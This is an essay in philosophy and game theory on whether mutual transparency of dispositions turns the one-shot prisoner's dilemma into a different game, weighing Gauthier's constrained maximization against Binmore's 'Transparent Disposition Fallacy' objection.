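# Whether mutual transparency turns the one-shot prisoner's dilemma into a different game

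## The one-shot prisoner's dilemma and players who can see each other's dispositions

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In standard game theory, a rational player who plays this game only once defects. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed, arguing in the 1980s that rational people who could see what kind of player they were facing would cooperate, and would be right to. The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore and others replied that people who can see each other's dispositions, and cannot act against them, are playing a different game. On this view, their cooperation is no evidence against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. The dispute began in moral philosophy, but it also arises for computer programs that can read each other's source code before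 they act.

### The game

A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, each gets a token sentence on a lesser charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker devised the story to explain to psychologists a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried out on two colleagues in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

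Call silence cooperating and confession defecting, and let higher numbers stand for outcomes that a player likes better. A player who defects alone gets 3, the temptation. Mutual cooperation pays each player the reward of 2, and mutual defection pays each the punishment of 1. A player who cooperates alone gets 0, the sucker's payoff. Name the players Ada and Ben, and put Ada's payoff first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
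|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ada defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ada and Ben choose separately. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, specifies that each choice is logically and causally independent of the other, so nothing Ada does now can change what Ben does.

If Ben cooperates, Ada gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets her one more in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do, or even know what he wants. One option strictly dominates another if it gives a player more whatever the other player chooses, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Ada. Ben's position is the same, so he defects too, and each gets 1 when both could have had 2 by cooperating.

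A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who switches to cooperating while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. Randomizing adds no other equilibrium, because Ada raises her expected payoff whenever she shifts probability from cooperating to defecting, whatever Ben does.

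So mutual defection, the only stable outcome, is also the only one that both players would trade for another. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal when no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Every outcome except mutual defection meets this definition.

With these payoffs, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives the other player 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry attributes the dilemma's central place in Gauthier's moral philosophy to a weaker version of this property, in which each player gains at least as much from the other's cooperation as they lose by their own.

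"One-shot" here means strictly one round, because someone who will meet the same partner again has ordinary selfish reasons to cooperate now. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds and often cooperated, but the mathematician John Nash pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Gauthier wanted a case for cooperation that would hold even if the players never met again.

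### Why it troubled Gauthier

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, lectures from when he was finishing his main book, Gauthier (1983) describes how he learned of the game. He had been working on the philosopher Kurt Baier's claim that the point of morality is to supply reasons that overrule self-interest in cases where everyone would be harmed if everyone followed it. He presented a paper on the claim in Los Angeles, probably in November 1965. Afterwards a colleague, Howard Sobel, took him aside, sketched a matrix and told him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma.

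Gauthier at first took this as bad news for morality. In a 1967 article he wrote that a person who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. By 1983 he thought he had been wrong. *Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) gives his full case for the change of mind, and is meant to show that keeping fair agreements is rational for someone who cares only about how well they themselves do.

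His opponent in it is the Foole, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who is happy to make agreements but doubts that he should keep them when breaking them benefits him. Suppose Ada and Ben promise each other to cooperate. The promise doesn't change the numbers in the table, so defecting still gives each of them a payoff one higher than cooperating does. If both reason like the Foole, both will defect despite their promises.

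Gauthier thought it a bad answer to the Foole to say that selfishness defeats itself because selfish players all do worse than they might. Ada can reply that she did the best she could against what Ben did, and that her loss came from his choice. A group can do worse than it might even when no member makes a mistake. Persuading Ada requires showing that she herself would do better with a different disposition.

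Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes those who break their word. Punishment changes the payoffs so that defecting is no longer the better choice. Gauthier called this an external constraint and noted that policing takes resources. He understood morality as an internal constraint, which a person adopts voluntarily and which changes neither the available options nor their values. He was therefore claiming to solve the problem without changing the payoff table.

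### Dispositions, and how well others can read them

Gauthier compared two dispositions by how much each benefits the player who has it, rather than comparing individual acts. A disposition is a standing rule that determines how a player will act, possibly depending on what the other player is like.

A straightforward maximizer chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, given their beliefs about the other player. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that act is always to defect.

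A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. The book's definition is broader because it has to cover all kinds of bargains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), a constrained maximizer does her part in bringing about a fair and optimal outcome if she expects the others to do theirs and if she gains when everyone does so. Fairness is hardly an issue in the prisoner's dilemma, since mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players prefer to mutual defection.

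A constrained maximizer will not let a known defector exploit her. But when she faces a partner who is going to cooperate, she cooperates and takes 2, though she could get 3 by defecting. This distinguishes her from a selfish player with unusually good foresight, and Gauthier insisted that "constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise".

How much this helps her depends on what other people can see. Players are transparent when each can see the other's disposition fully and correctly. They are translucent when others can read their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. Gauthier thought real people were translucent, and used transparency as the simpler case for setting out the argument.

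### The argument for transparent players

1. Before they play, Ada and Ben each settle on a disposition, straightforward or constrained maximization, and each sees correctly which one the other has.
2. A straightforward maximizer defects against everybody, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does.
3. A constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer sees this coming and defects as well. Each gets 1, the same as two straightforward maximizers get from each other.
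4. Two constrained maximizers recognize each other, expect cooperation and cooperate. Each gets 2.
5. Constrained maximization therefore never pays less than straightforward maximization, and it pays more when the other player is also a constrained maximizer.
6. So a person who wants the highest payoff for herself has reason to become a constrained maximizer.
7. Since it is rational to have the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Ada acts rationally when she cooperates with Ben, although defecting at that moment would have brought her 3.

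The argument does not rely on reputation. Gauthier asks the reader to imagine someone who knows she will face such a situation only once in her life. If she and her partner can see each other's dispositions, steps 1 to 6 hold unchanged.

Step 4 relies on an assumption that is easy to miss. Two people can both follow the rule "cooperate if I expect you to" and still defect, if each expects the other to defect. Gauthier assumes that once they recognize each other, each will expect the other to cooperate.

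The obvious reply is to apply the dominance argument again, this time to dispositions. Let *x* be the chance that Ben cooperates. As a straightforward maximizer, Ada expects 3*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 2*x*. As a constrained maximizer who foresees Ben's act and matches it, she expects 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*. Straightforward maximization therefore seems to do better whenever there is any chance that Ben cooperates. Sobel (1987), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier compared an argument for straightforward maximization with his own and rejected the first.

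The rejoinder goes wrong because *x* is not the same number in the two sums. Ben can see what Ada is. If she is a straightforward maximizer, he will defect whichever kind he is, so *x* is 0 and she gets 1. If she is a constrained maximizer, *x* is the chance, *r*, that Ben is one too, and she expects 1 + *r*. The constrained maximizer's whole advantage comes from a link between what Ada is and what Ben does. Transparency supplies that link, which is not in the payoff table.

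Sobel was not satisfied with either argument. Gauthier has each player treat the dispositions of others as fixed while choosing her own, and Sobel asks what happens if the others are choosing theirs with hers in mind. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds that Gauthier's argument arguably fits only a single reasoner who joins a population that merely follows rules. This worry seems to me too reasonable to dismiss, since Gauthier's subject was a society in which everyone reasons.

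### When the players are only translucent

If a good disposition is worth having because others reward it, faking one well should be worth even more. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, recalls suggesting to Gauthier that it would be best to seem trustworthy and break one's promises whenever doing so was to one's advantage. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent to keep up this deception reliably, so on balance it is better to really be trustworthy. The problem cannot arise among transparent players, but among translucent ones, whether it is better to be trustworthy or to fake it depends on how often people misread each other.

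The payoffs used here show how often is too often. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers among the people Ada might meet. When two of them meet, let *p* be the chance that they recognize each other and cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, let *q* be the chance that she takes him for one of her own kind, cooperates and gets 0 while he gets 3; otherwise both defect. The expected payoffs are then:

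- constrained maximizer: *r*(1 + *p*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 2*rq*

The constrained maximizer does better exactly when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or, if *q* is above zero, when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must recognize each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers fool them. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio must exceed eleven, so even constrained maximizers who always recognize each other do better only if straightforward maximizers exploit them in fewer than one in eleven of their meetings. Full transparency is the case where *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.

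This is why Gauthier attached conditions to his claim about real people. Constrained maximizers can expect to do better if they form a significant part of the population, can identify one another reasonably well and can avoid misidentifying the others. Whether any actual society meets those conditions is an empirical question that game theory cannot answer.

### Two conclusions from one argument

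Step 7 can be disputed separately. Parfit, for example, accepts that a disposition can be worth acquiring but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. But suppose that Gauthier is right about every step, including this one, and that Ada and Ben are transparent constrained maximizers who cooperate and get 2 each. What has he shown about the prisoner's dilemma?

Perhaps defecting in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is irrational, at least against a partner one can see to be a constrained maximizer. On this view, Ada and Ben have the payoffs in the table, both are rational, and both cooperate, so the standard account of rational choice must be wrong. Gauthier believed something close to this, and his demand for an internal constraint commits him to it, because if options and payoffs stay the same, Ada and Ben are still in the dilemma when they cooperate. Sugden cites Binmore for the objection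 that such a claim contradicts the basic logic of game theory, and defends Gauthier against that charge in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. On Sugden's reading, payoffs represent what a player prefers and do not by definition determine what she does in a game, so the claim that rational players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is coherent, though it may still be false.

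Or perhaps Ada and Ben are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. In steps 1 to 6, Ada chose a disposition that Ben could see, and his act depended on it. She could not take 3 from a cooperating partner, which is the result that makes defecting attractive in the original table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory and ethics describes the dilemma as "transformed" into another game once the players choose between the two kinds of maximization. If that description is right, Gauthier's argument is about how to play a different game and does not weaken the dominance argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

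## What makes two situations the same game

Whether transparent players are still in a prisoner's dilemma depends on what makes two games the same. Game theorists describe a game by its players, the strategies open to each, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoffs, which represent how each player ranks the possible outcomes. A strategy is a complete plan that covers every position in which a player might have to act. Some would add the players' expectations about how others will respond. Someone who objects that "it is a different game" may mean that any of these elements has changed. Only some such changes make cooperation rational.

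Two situations with different stories can be the same game, because the story is not one of the game's elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does, yet both prefer swapping to both keeping. Bill and Rose are therefore in the same game as the prisoners.

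The order of moves also doesn't matter by itself. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, draws the game as a tree in which one player moves first and the other then moves without knowing what the first did, so the second player's two decision points lie in a single information set. Hausman treats this as equivalent to moving at the same time. If Ada confesses on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, and no news passes between the cells, they have played the game in the original table.

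In Hausman's version, the payoff numbers only rank the outcomes, so Ada's 3 could become 12,468 without changing the game. A ranking is enough for the dominance argument. The case of translucent players required expected payoffs, which also depend on the distances between the numbers, so fewer changes leave the game the same. One can still multiply all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number and add a constant. Tewolde and Conitzer describe it as a widely used fact that this changes neither the players' best responses nor the equilibria.

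Beyond this, there is no single standard for calling two games the same. *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra* opens by asking when two games are equivalent and answers that there are several natural candidates. Two game trees can produce the same table of strategies and payoffs but differ in what each player can see. It is more useful here to ask which element of the game has changed and whether the case for defecting depended on it.

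Suppose we add a third strategy, refusing to play, and both players get 1.5 if either refuses. The Encyclopedia calls this an optional prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because Ada can raise her payoff from 1 to 1.5 by refusing. Mutual cooperation isn't one either, because either player can still get 3 by defecting while the other cooperates. In every equilibrium at least one player refuses, so they both do better than under mutual defection but still don't cooperate.

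### Hume's two farmers

A change in timing and information can have even less effect. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. If Ben's is ripe today and Ada's tomorrow, Ada decides today whether to help Ben, and tomorrow Ben, who knows what she did, decides whether to help her. Suppose a farmer who neither gives nor gets help ends up with 1, getting help adds 2, and giving it subtracts 1 for the effort. These payoffs match those in the original table.

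Hume expected the farmers to fail to help each other. They have no kindness for each other, so whoever helps first can't count on help in return, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

Ada still has two strategies. Ben now has four, because his plan has to cover both of the things she might do. Ada's payoff comes first:

| | Ben always cooperates | Ben always defects | Ben copies Ada | Ben does the opposite |
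|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ada cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ada defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. The most promising cell is the one in which Ada cooperates and Ben copies her. Ada has no reason to change, since defecting would bring her 1 instead of 2, but Ben can get 3 by switching to "always defect", so this is not an equilibrium. In the rest of the top row, Ada gains by defecting. In the bottom row, where Ada defects, Ben gains by switching to "always defect" if his strategy is to always cooperate or to do the opposite of Ada. If his strategy is to copy her, Ada gains by cooperating. If he always defects, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this cell is an equilibrium. Ben could also randomize between "always defect" and "copy Ada". As long as he copies no more than half the time, Ada has no reason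 to cooperate, and both still defect.

The reasoning that leads there is different, though. Ada no longer has a dominant strategy, because she does better by helping if Ben copies her, so she has to work out what he will do. If she helps him, he can get 2 by helping her back or 3 by staying at home. If she does not, he can get 0 by helping or 1 by staying at home. He stays at home either way, so she would get 0 by helping and 1 by staying at home, and she stays at home too. The Encyclopedia calls such a game an equilibrium prisoner's dilemma, to distinguish it from one in which defecting is dominant for both players.

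The result is the same if a coin toss decides who goes first, instead of Ben always going second. Each player then needs a first move and a plan for going second, which makes eight combinations each, and by the Encyclopedia's calculation the only equilibrium is for both to defect whether they go first or second. Hume's remedy was the convention of promising, under which anyone who breaks their word is never trusted again. It works by making the farmers' future dealings depend on what they do now, so they are no longer in a one-shot game.

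So the farmers are in a changed game, with new strategies and new information, but they still get 1 each. Seeing Ada's act does not help because Ben sees it only after it is done and cannot change it. He has the same reason to defect as he had in his cell.

The situation would be different if Ada could see Ben's rule before she acted. Suppose Ben first nails one of his four plans to the gate and cannot depart from it. If he posts "always defect", Ada defects and he gets 1. If he posts "always cooperate" or "do the opposite", she defects and he gets 0. If he posts "copy Ada", she gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she cooperates and he also gets 2. Ben therefore posts "copy Ada", and both harvests come in, even though neither farmer cares more about the other than before.

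The notice has to be both visible and binding. If Ada cannot read it before she chooses, she and Ben are again playing the game in the two-by-four table. If Ben can ignore it once she has helped him, he will take his 3, and Ada, foreseeing this, will not help. Gauthier's transparency is like the notice on the gate because it shows a player's rule, but it is more complicated because both players' rules are visible and each has to respond to the other. Binmore's objection concerns the binding, which lets players make commitments that the prisoner's dilemma does not allow.

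### Can a player who cooperates be in a prisoner's dilemma?

A quicker argument that Ada and Ben are not in a prisoner's dilemma is that they cooperated. This argument relies on the revealed-preference reading of payoffs, in which the numbers in the table only record what the players would choose.

Binmore reads payoffs in this way. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, describes Binmore's procedure. To fill in Ada's side of the table, Binmore asks what she would do if she knew that Ben was going to cooperate. If she would defect, he writes a larger number for defecting alone (3) than for mutual cooperation (2). He then asks what she would do if she knew that Ben was going to defect. On this account, the 3 is larger than the 2 because Ada would defect, so the difference can't be her reason for defecting. If her answers produce the prisoner's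 dilemma and she is consistent, she will defect when she plays it. If she cooperates, the numbers in the table are wrong. Defining payoffs this way leaves little to argue about, and Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, calls the analysis of the game trivial.

If this view of payoffs is right, Gauthier's argument fails regardless of transparency, because two consistent players who cooperate cannot be playing a prisoner's dilemma.

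Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that rational players defect, but argues that choices made in a game cannot define its payoffs. Ada chooses a row of the table and Ben chooses the column. She never chooses between cooperating together and defecting alone, so her choices in the game cannot show which she prefers. Lehtinen borrows a clearer case from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he proposes, she accepts or refuses. He likes acceptance best and refusal least. His choices cannot reveal that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because Elizabeth decides between them.

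Binmore could reply that he means hypothetical choices, made outside the game. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what a player would choose if someone offered her the outcomes directly. But Ada doesn't face that choice when she plays, because she doesn't know what Ben will do. Getting from her hypothetical choices to her actual one requires a further principle, such as "never choose a dominated option". And if hypothetical choices could settle how she plays, it would be hard to say why only the ones Binmore uses should count. Ada would also choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection if she were offered those two outcomes. She can't make that choice in the game, but she can't make the choices Binmore uses either, since they require her to know what Ben will do.

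Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that revealed preference is an unclear notion that economists should abandon. Lehtinen keeps a more modest rule, which Binmore also defends, that the description of a game should include everything that motivates the players in the payoffs, and that those payoffs should then stay fixed while we work out how to play it. Under this rule, a player who maximizes her expected payoff still defects, but a player who cooperates may still be in a prisoner's dilemma. She may be irrational, or she may be following a different principle of choice. Gauthier was proposing such a principle, so a definition of payoffs cannot refute him. This is also why Sugden could defend Gauthier's claim as coherent.

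### Payoffs in money

The rule about describing the game properly is hard to follow because a table of money or prison sentences may leave out much of what the players care about. Hausman treats payoffs as a player's total evaluation of each outcome. If Ada would feel wretched about sending Ben to prison, that feeling belongs in her payoffs, so the prosecutor's offer alone does not determine them.

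*Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000) distinguishes between a game form, a game protocol and a game. A game form specifies who moves when, with what options and what knowledge. A game protocol adds the material results, usually sums of money. A game also includes the players' own preferences over the ways play might go. Experimenters control the protocol but have to guess at the game. In one of Weibull's examples, a proposer can offer to split a sum 50/50 or 90/10 in their own favour, and the other player can reject the 90/10 split, which leaves both with nothing. Each player can rank the three possible outcomes in six orders, so the same protocol can be any of 36 games. In some of them, game theory predicts that the other player would reject the 90/10 split. A prisoner's dilemma played for money has four outcomes, which allow 576 pairs of rankings.

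Hausman (2005), in *'Testing' game theory*, suggests that experimenters may use the theory to learn which game their subjects are playing. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran four versions of the prisoner's dilemma that differed only in how much money mutual cooperation paid. Each participant played once. The cooperation rate rose from 23% in the version that paid least to 60% in the one that paid most. In all four versions, defecting earned a player more money whatever the other player did, so rational people who cared only about their own earnings would never have cooperated. Many participants must have cared about something else or reasoned differently, and the rates alone do not show which.

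### Morality as a change of preferences

If concern for other people belongs in the payoffs, perhaps morality has its effect there. The philosopher Steven Kuhn, who wrote the Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma, has proposed that morality works by changing people's preferences, and so their payoffs. On this view, a moral person still pursues what she most wants, but morality has changed what that is.

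Suppose Ada comes to value each unit that goes to Ben at some fraction *w* of a unit for herself. Cooperating takes 1 unit from her and gives him 2, so it strictly dominates defecting when *w* is greater than one half. If she cares about Ben as much as about herself, her payoffs become 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one of them defects, and 2 for mutual defection.

Weaker concern can be enough when mutual cooperation brings a higher reward. If that reward rises from 2 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, Ada prefers to cooperate with a cooperative partner once *w* exceeds 0.2, although against a defector it must still exceed 0.5. If people differ in how much they care about others, this would produce the kind of rise in cooperation that Charness and his colleagues observed.

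A different change of preferences turns the game into a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Suppose that Ada and Ben care nothing for each other's welfare but dislike cheating someone who has cooperated, enough to lower the payoff from defecting alone from 3 to 1.5. That is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, so each player wants to cooperate if sufficiently confident that the other will. Letting one player move first, which did not help Hume's farmers, now leads both players to cooperate. Ada knows that if she helps Ben, he will prefer the 2 he gets by returning the favour to the 1.5 he gets by staying at home, so she helps him.

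To adopt Kuhn's proposal, Gauthier would have to give up the claim that morality is a constraint. If a constrained maximizer's payoffs have changed so that she prefers to cooperate, she has nothing to constrain, and a straightforward maximizer with her preferences would also cooperate.

The objection from transparency also leaves the payoffs unchanged and concerns strategies and information instead. Removing the visibility shows the difference. Two people who care about each other as much as about themselves will both cooperate even in separate cells, where neither can tell anything about the other. If two of Gauthier's constrained maximizers are separated in the same way, Ben's choice no longer depends on Ada's disposition, and she loses the advantage it gave her.

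A real situation can involve both kinds of change. Someone who hates to be seen cheating has different payoffs when other people can see her. And if Ada is deciding whether to become a person who cares about Ben, she has to judge by her current preferences. By those preferences, caring about him benefits her only if it leads him to treat her better, which requires him to be able to see that she cares.

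But Gauthier held the payoffs for acts fixed. If we accept that, any change in the game must be in what the players can choose and what they can see.

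## Binmore's objection, premise by premise

Gauthier's Ada chooses a disposition before she chooses an act, and Ben sees that disposition before he chooses his own act. Neither happens in the prisoners' cells. According to the different-game objection, these two additions produce all the cooperation. Step by step:

1. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has two options, cooperating and defecting, and chooses between them independently of the other.
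2. A disposition that Ben can see benefits Ada only if it makes him more likely to cooperate. It does so only if it binds her, so that what he sees settles what she will do.
3. Choosing a disposition that is both visible and binding is a move that the prisoner's dilemma does not contain.
4. So when two players cooperate because each has chosen such a disposition, they have reached an equilibrium of another game.
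5. That equilibrium is no evidence against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting still strictly dominates.

Suppose a defender of Gauthier replies that the disposition does not bind. Then Ada can still cooperate or defect when the time comes to act, even though she has shown Ben that she is a constrained maximizer. Defecting dominates, so she defects. Ben can work this out in advance, so he can no longer use the disposition he saw to predict what she will do, and he defects too. Gauthier needed the players to cooperate in a real prisoner's dilemma, but on this version they are in one and don't cooperate.

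The numbered argument is a reconstruction that omits some of Binmore's best-known complaints about Gauthier. He does not state the whole argument in either his 1988 paper or his 2006 article on the subject.

### Acts that do not influence each other

In his 2015 chapter, Binmore recalls that when he misbehaved, his mother asked what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He silently answered that he was not everybody, and that his behaviour would not change anyone else's. He finds his mother's mistake in Spinoza, who held that reason could not recommend treachery to one man without recommending it to all, and in Kant's categorical imperative.

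Binmore's answer to his mother depends on the independence of the players' choices. Let *a* be the chance that Ada cooperates and *b* the chance that Ben does. Ada gets 1 if both defect. Her own cooperation lowers her payoff by 1 and Ben's raises it by 2, so she expects 1 − *a* + 2*b*. If *b* stays the same whatever she does, she does best by setting *a* to 0. If Ben can see *a* and matches it, her expected payoff becomes 1 + *a*, and she does best by setting *a* to 1. More generally, if *b* rises *k* times as much as *a*, she does best by cooperating when *k* is greater than one half.

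In the prisoner's dilemma *k* is 0, and between transparent constrained maximizers it is 1. So Gauthier's argument works only where the players' choices are far from independent, but the prisoner's dilemma is defined as a game in which they are independent.

Once Ada and Ben have their dispositions and have seen each other's, nothing Ada does affects what Ben does. But she has already influenced him by choosing the disposition he sees, and the original table has no row for that choice.

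The objection requires that Ada choose to be a constrained maximizer. If her upbringing made her one, she never made an extra move, although Ben still knows something about her that a prisoner in a separate cell would not. Gauthier cannot give this reply, because his argument was meant to give her a reason to become a constrained maximizer.

### What the other player sees

Whether a disposition has to bind depends partly on what exactly Ben observes. Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, distinguishes "behaviour games", in which the other party responds to a prediction of what the player will do, from "disposition games", in which they respond to a judgement of what the player is disposed to do.

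One of Barnes's disposition games is the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A host offers a guest a fortune for intending, tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make the guest ill for a day. The host pays before the guest is due to drink, so a guest who has formed the intention gains nothing by carrying it out. The host could turn this into a behaviour game by basing the payment on a prediction of whether the guest will drink.

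Barnes also classes a version of the prisoner's dilemma as a disposition game. For Barnes, a disposition tends to make a person act in a certain way, but the person can have it without acting on it. Ada would therefore like a disposition to cooperate that is strong enough for Ben to notice but weak enough for her to overcome. Barnes argues that followers of the orthodox theory can manage something like this by manipulating their own weakness of will, and that they do significantly better than Gauthier's followers in disposition games but marginally worse in behaviour games.

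Barnes's argument supports the claim that a visible disposition must bind the person who has it. If Ben responds only to Ada's tendency, *b* no longer depends on *a* once he has observed her, and she does best by defecting. But defecting gets her 3 only if Ben trusts the tendency he sees. If he reasons as she does, he ignores it and also defects, and each gets 1.

Gauthier can avoid this by saying that transparency reveals a rule that settles the act, as in the argument for transparent players. A player who can show the rule and then break it does not have the disposition to follow it. But then adopting the rule amounts to making a commitment. MacIntosh distinguishes a disposition that works as an irrevocable mechanism from one that consists in changed preferences. Choosing an irrevocable mechanism is the extra move described in the objection. Changed preferences change the payoffs, which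 Gauthier wanted to leave alone.

One possibility remains, and the objection is weakest against it. Perhaps Ada is free to defect but cooperates because she judges it rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring. Ben could then correctly predict that she will cooperate, even though no mechanism forces her to. The non-binding half of the objection rules out this case by assuming that a rational player who is free to defect will do so. Gauthier denies this assumption, so it needs a separate defence, which repeating the dominance argument does not provide.

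### Binmore's demand for an enforcement mechanism

Critics who claim that the game is different often add that people cannot commit themselves unless something enforces the commitment, and that people cannot read each other well enough to know who is committed. The first claim is about what follows from the description of a game. The other two are about what people can do, and each could be true or false on its own.

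Binmore (1988) directs the complaint about enforcement at Gauthier's theory of constrained maximization near the end of *Social Contract II*, a paper mostly about bargaining. He grants that people could design better societies if they could make unbreakable commitments, and that they would often have an interest in making them. But he considers it indefensible to claim that people can make such commitments "in the absence of a suitable enforcement mechanism".

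He bases this on a rule for building models of a social contract. A theorist should impose as few unexplained constraints on the players as possible and give them no unexplained freedoms, such as the power to commit. Binmore writes that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment", and he credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that commitments need something to make them binding. A theorist who assumes an enforcer without explaining where it came from breaks the rule.

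Binmore illustrates the problem with an example of an empty threat. Adam makes a demand, and Eve can only take what is left or refuse it. She might plan to refuse anything less than a good share, and if Adam believed this, he would leave her that share. But once he has demanded more, refusing would only make her worse off, so a rational Eve accepts. Adam foresees this and demands nearly everything. Game theorists exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players' strategies are in equilibrium in every part of the game, including parts that play never reaches. In Hume's story, Ben's promise to help Ada tomorrow fails the same test as Eve's threat.

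In a passage that Binmore quotes, Gauthier dismisses certain bargaining threats because the players would not carry them out. A promise to cooperate needs backing just as much, and Gauthier backs it with the disposition. Binmore asks what backs the disposition. He thinks appealing to natural laws that oblige people to keep their agreements does not help, since one can then ask who polices those laws. Without an answer, rational people can only agree on self-policing arrangements, which means equilibria.

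Binmore did not rule out cooperation without an enforcer. He imagines two criminals who have agreed to exchange heroin for money, either of whom can walk away at any moment with whatever they are holding. Neither will hand over everything and wait, so they exchange a little at a time. In his numerical version, the buyer has $100, and each dollar is worth one cent to him unless he spends it on heroin. Each unit of heroin is worth one cent to the seller unless she sells it. They take turns, and at each turn a player can either stop or give the other something worth a cent to the giver and a dollar to the receiver.

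Whoever has the last turn gains a cent by stopping. The other player foresees this and stops one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so players who care about every cent never trade. Binmore doubts that real people are so exact. If they are content to come within a small margin of their best payoff, and that margin is larger than a cent, going through with the deal is an equilibrium for them. Ada and Ben cannot use this method in a one-shot game because they have only one exchange, with a full unit at stake.

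The enforcement argument seriously challenges Gauthier's account of people, because he offers an internal constraint but says little about how anyone acquires one. But the argument does not settle whether constrained maximizers are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the 1988 paper, Binmore argues neither that they are in a different game nor that dispositions are hard to read.

### Who says that the game is different

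Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, finds the material for the different-game claim in Binmore's writings of the 1990s, especially his essay "Bargaining and Morality" (1993). According to Beckmann, Binmore insists that once a game is defined, the background assumptions and the chosen standard for solving it determine the equilibrium, so nobody can improve the solution by appealing to something the definition leaves out. If a disposition lets a player credibly commit to a strategy at no cost, an ordinary game tree or table can represent it, and Beckmann says it should.

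Beckmann concludes more bluntly that if Gauthier's argument relies on changing the game, it amounts to "dissolving the prisoner's dilemma rather than solving it". Suppose rational players can either enter the prisoner's dilemma with their options open or adopt a disposition and give up any further choice. Beckmann notes that game theorists would describe adopting the disposition as equivalent to signing a binding contract, but concedes that this may be an impoverished picture of acting on a disposition.

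The logic of the comparison seems right. If a court fined Ada heavily for breaking her word, she and Ben would sign a contract and cooperate. That would be a good reason to want courts, but it would not show that a prisoner with no contract should stay silent.

The philosopher Joseph Mendola, who discussed Gauthier's book in the journal *Ethics* in 1987, may deserve some of the credit for this line of criticism. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) attributes the same criticism of Gauthier to both Mendola's article and Binmore's 1993 essay. The paper also warns that people often overestimate how flexible game-theoretic models are, so it stays close to the standard ways of writing games down.

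### The Transparent Disposition Fallacy

Binmore's objection is known as the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, a name he uses in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) when replying to a critic, the economist Paul Seabright. Seabright had endorsed psychological research on how people signal to one another, and Binmore answers that the idea is old. Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank, who wrote about involuntary facial expressions, had both proposed that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions. Charles Darwin had considered the idea at length long before them. Binmore says Darwin rejected it for much the same reasons that lead game theorists to reject "what we call the Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He doesn't give the reasons there. He refers readers to *Playing Fair* (*Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1*, 1994) and adds only that any newspaper contains innumerable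 accounts of successful deceit.

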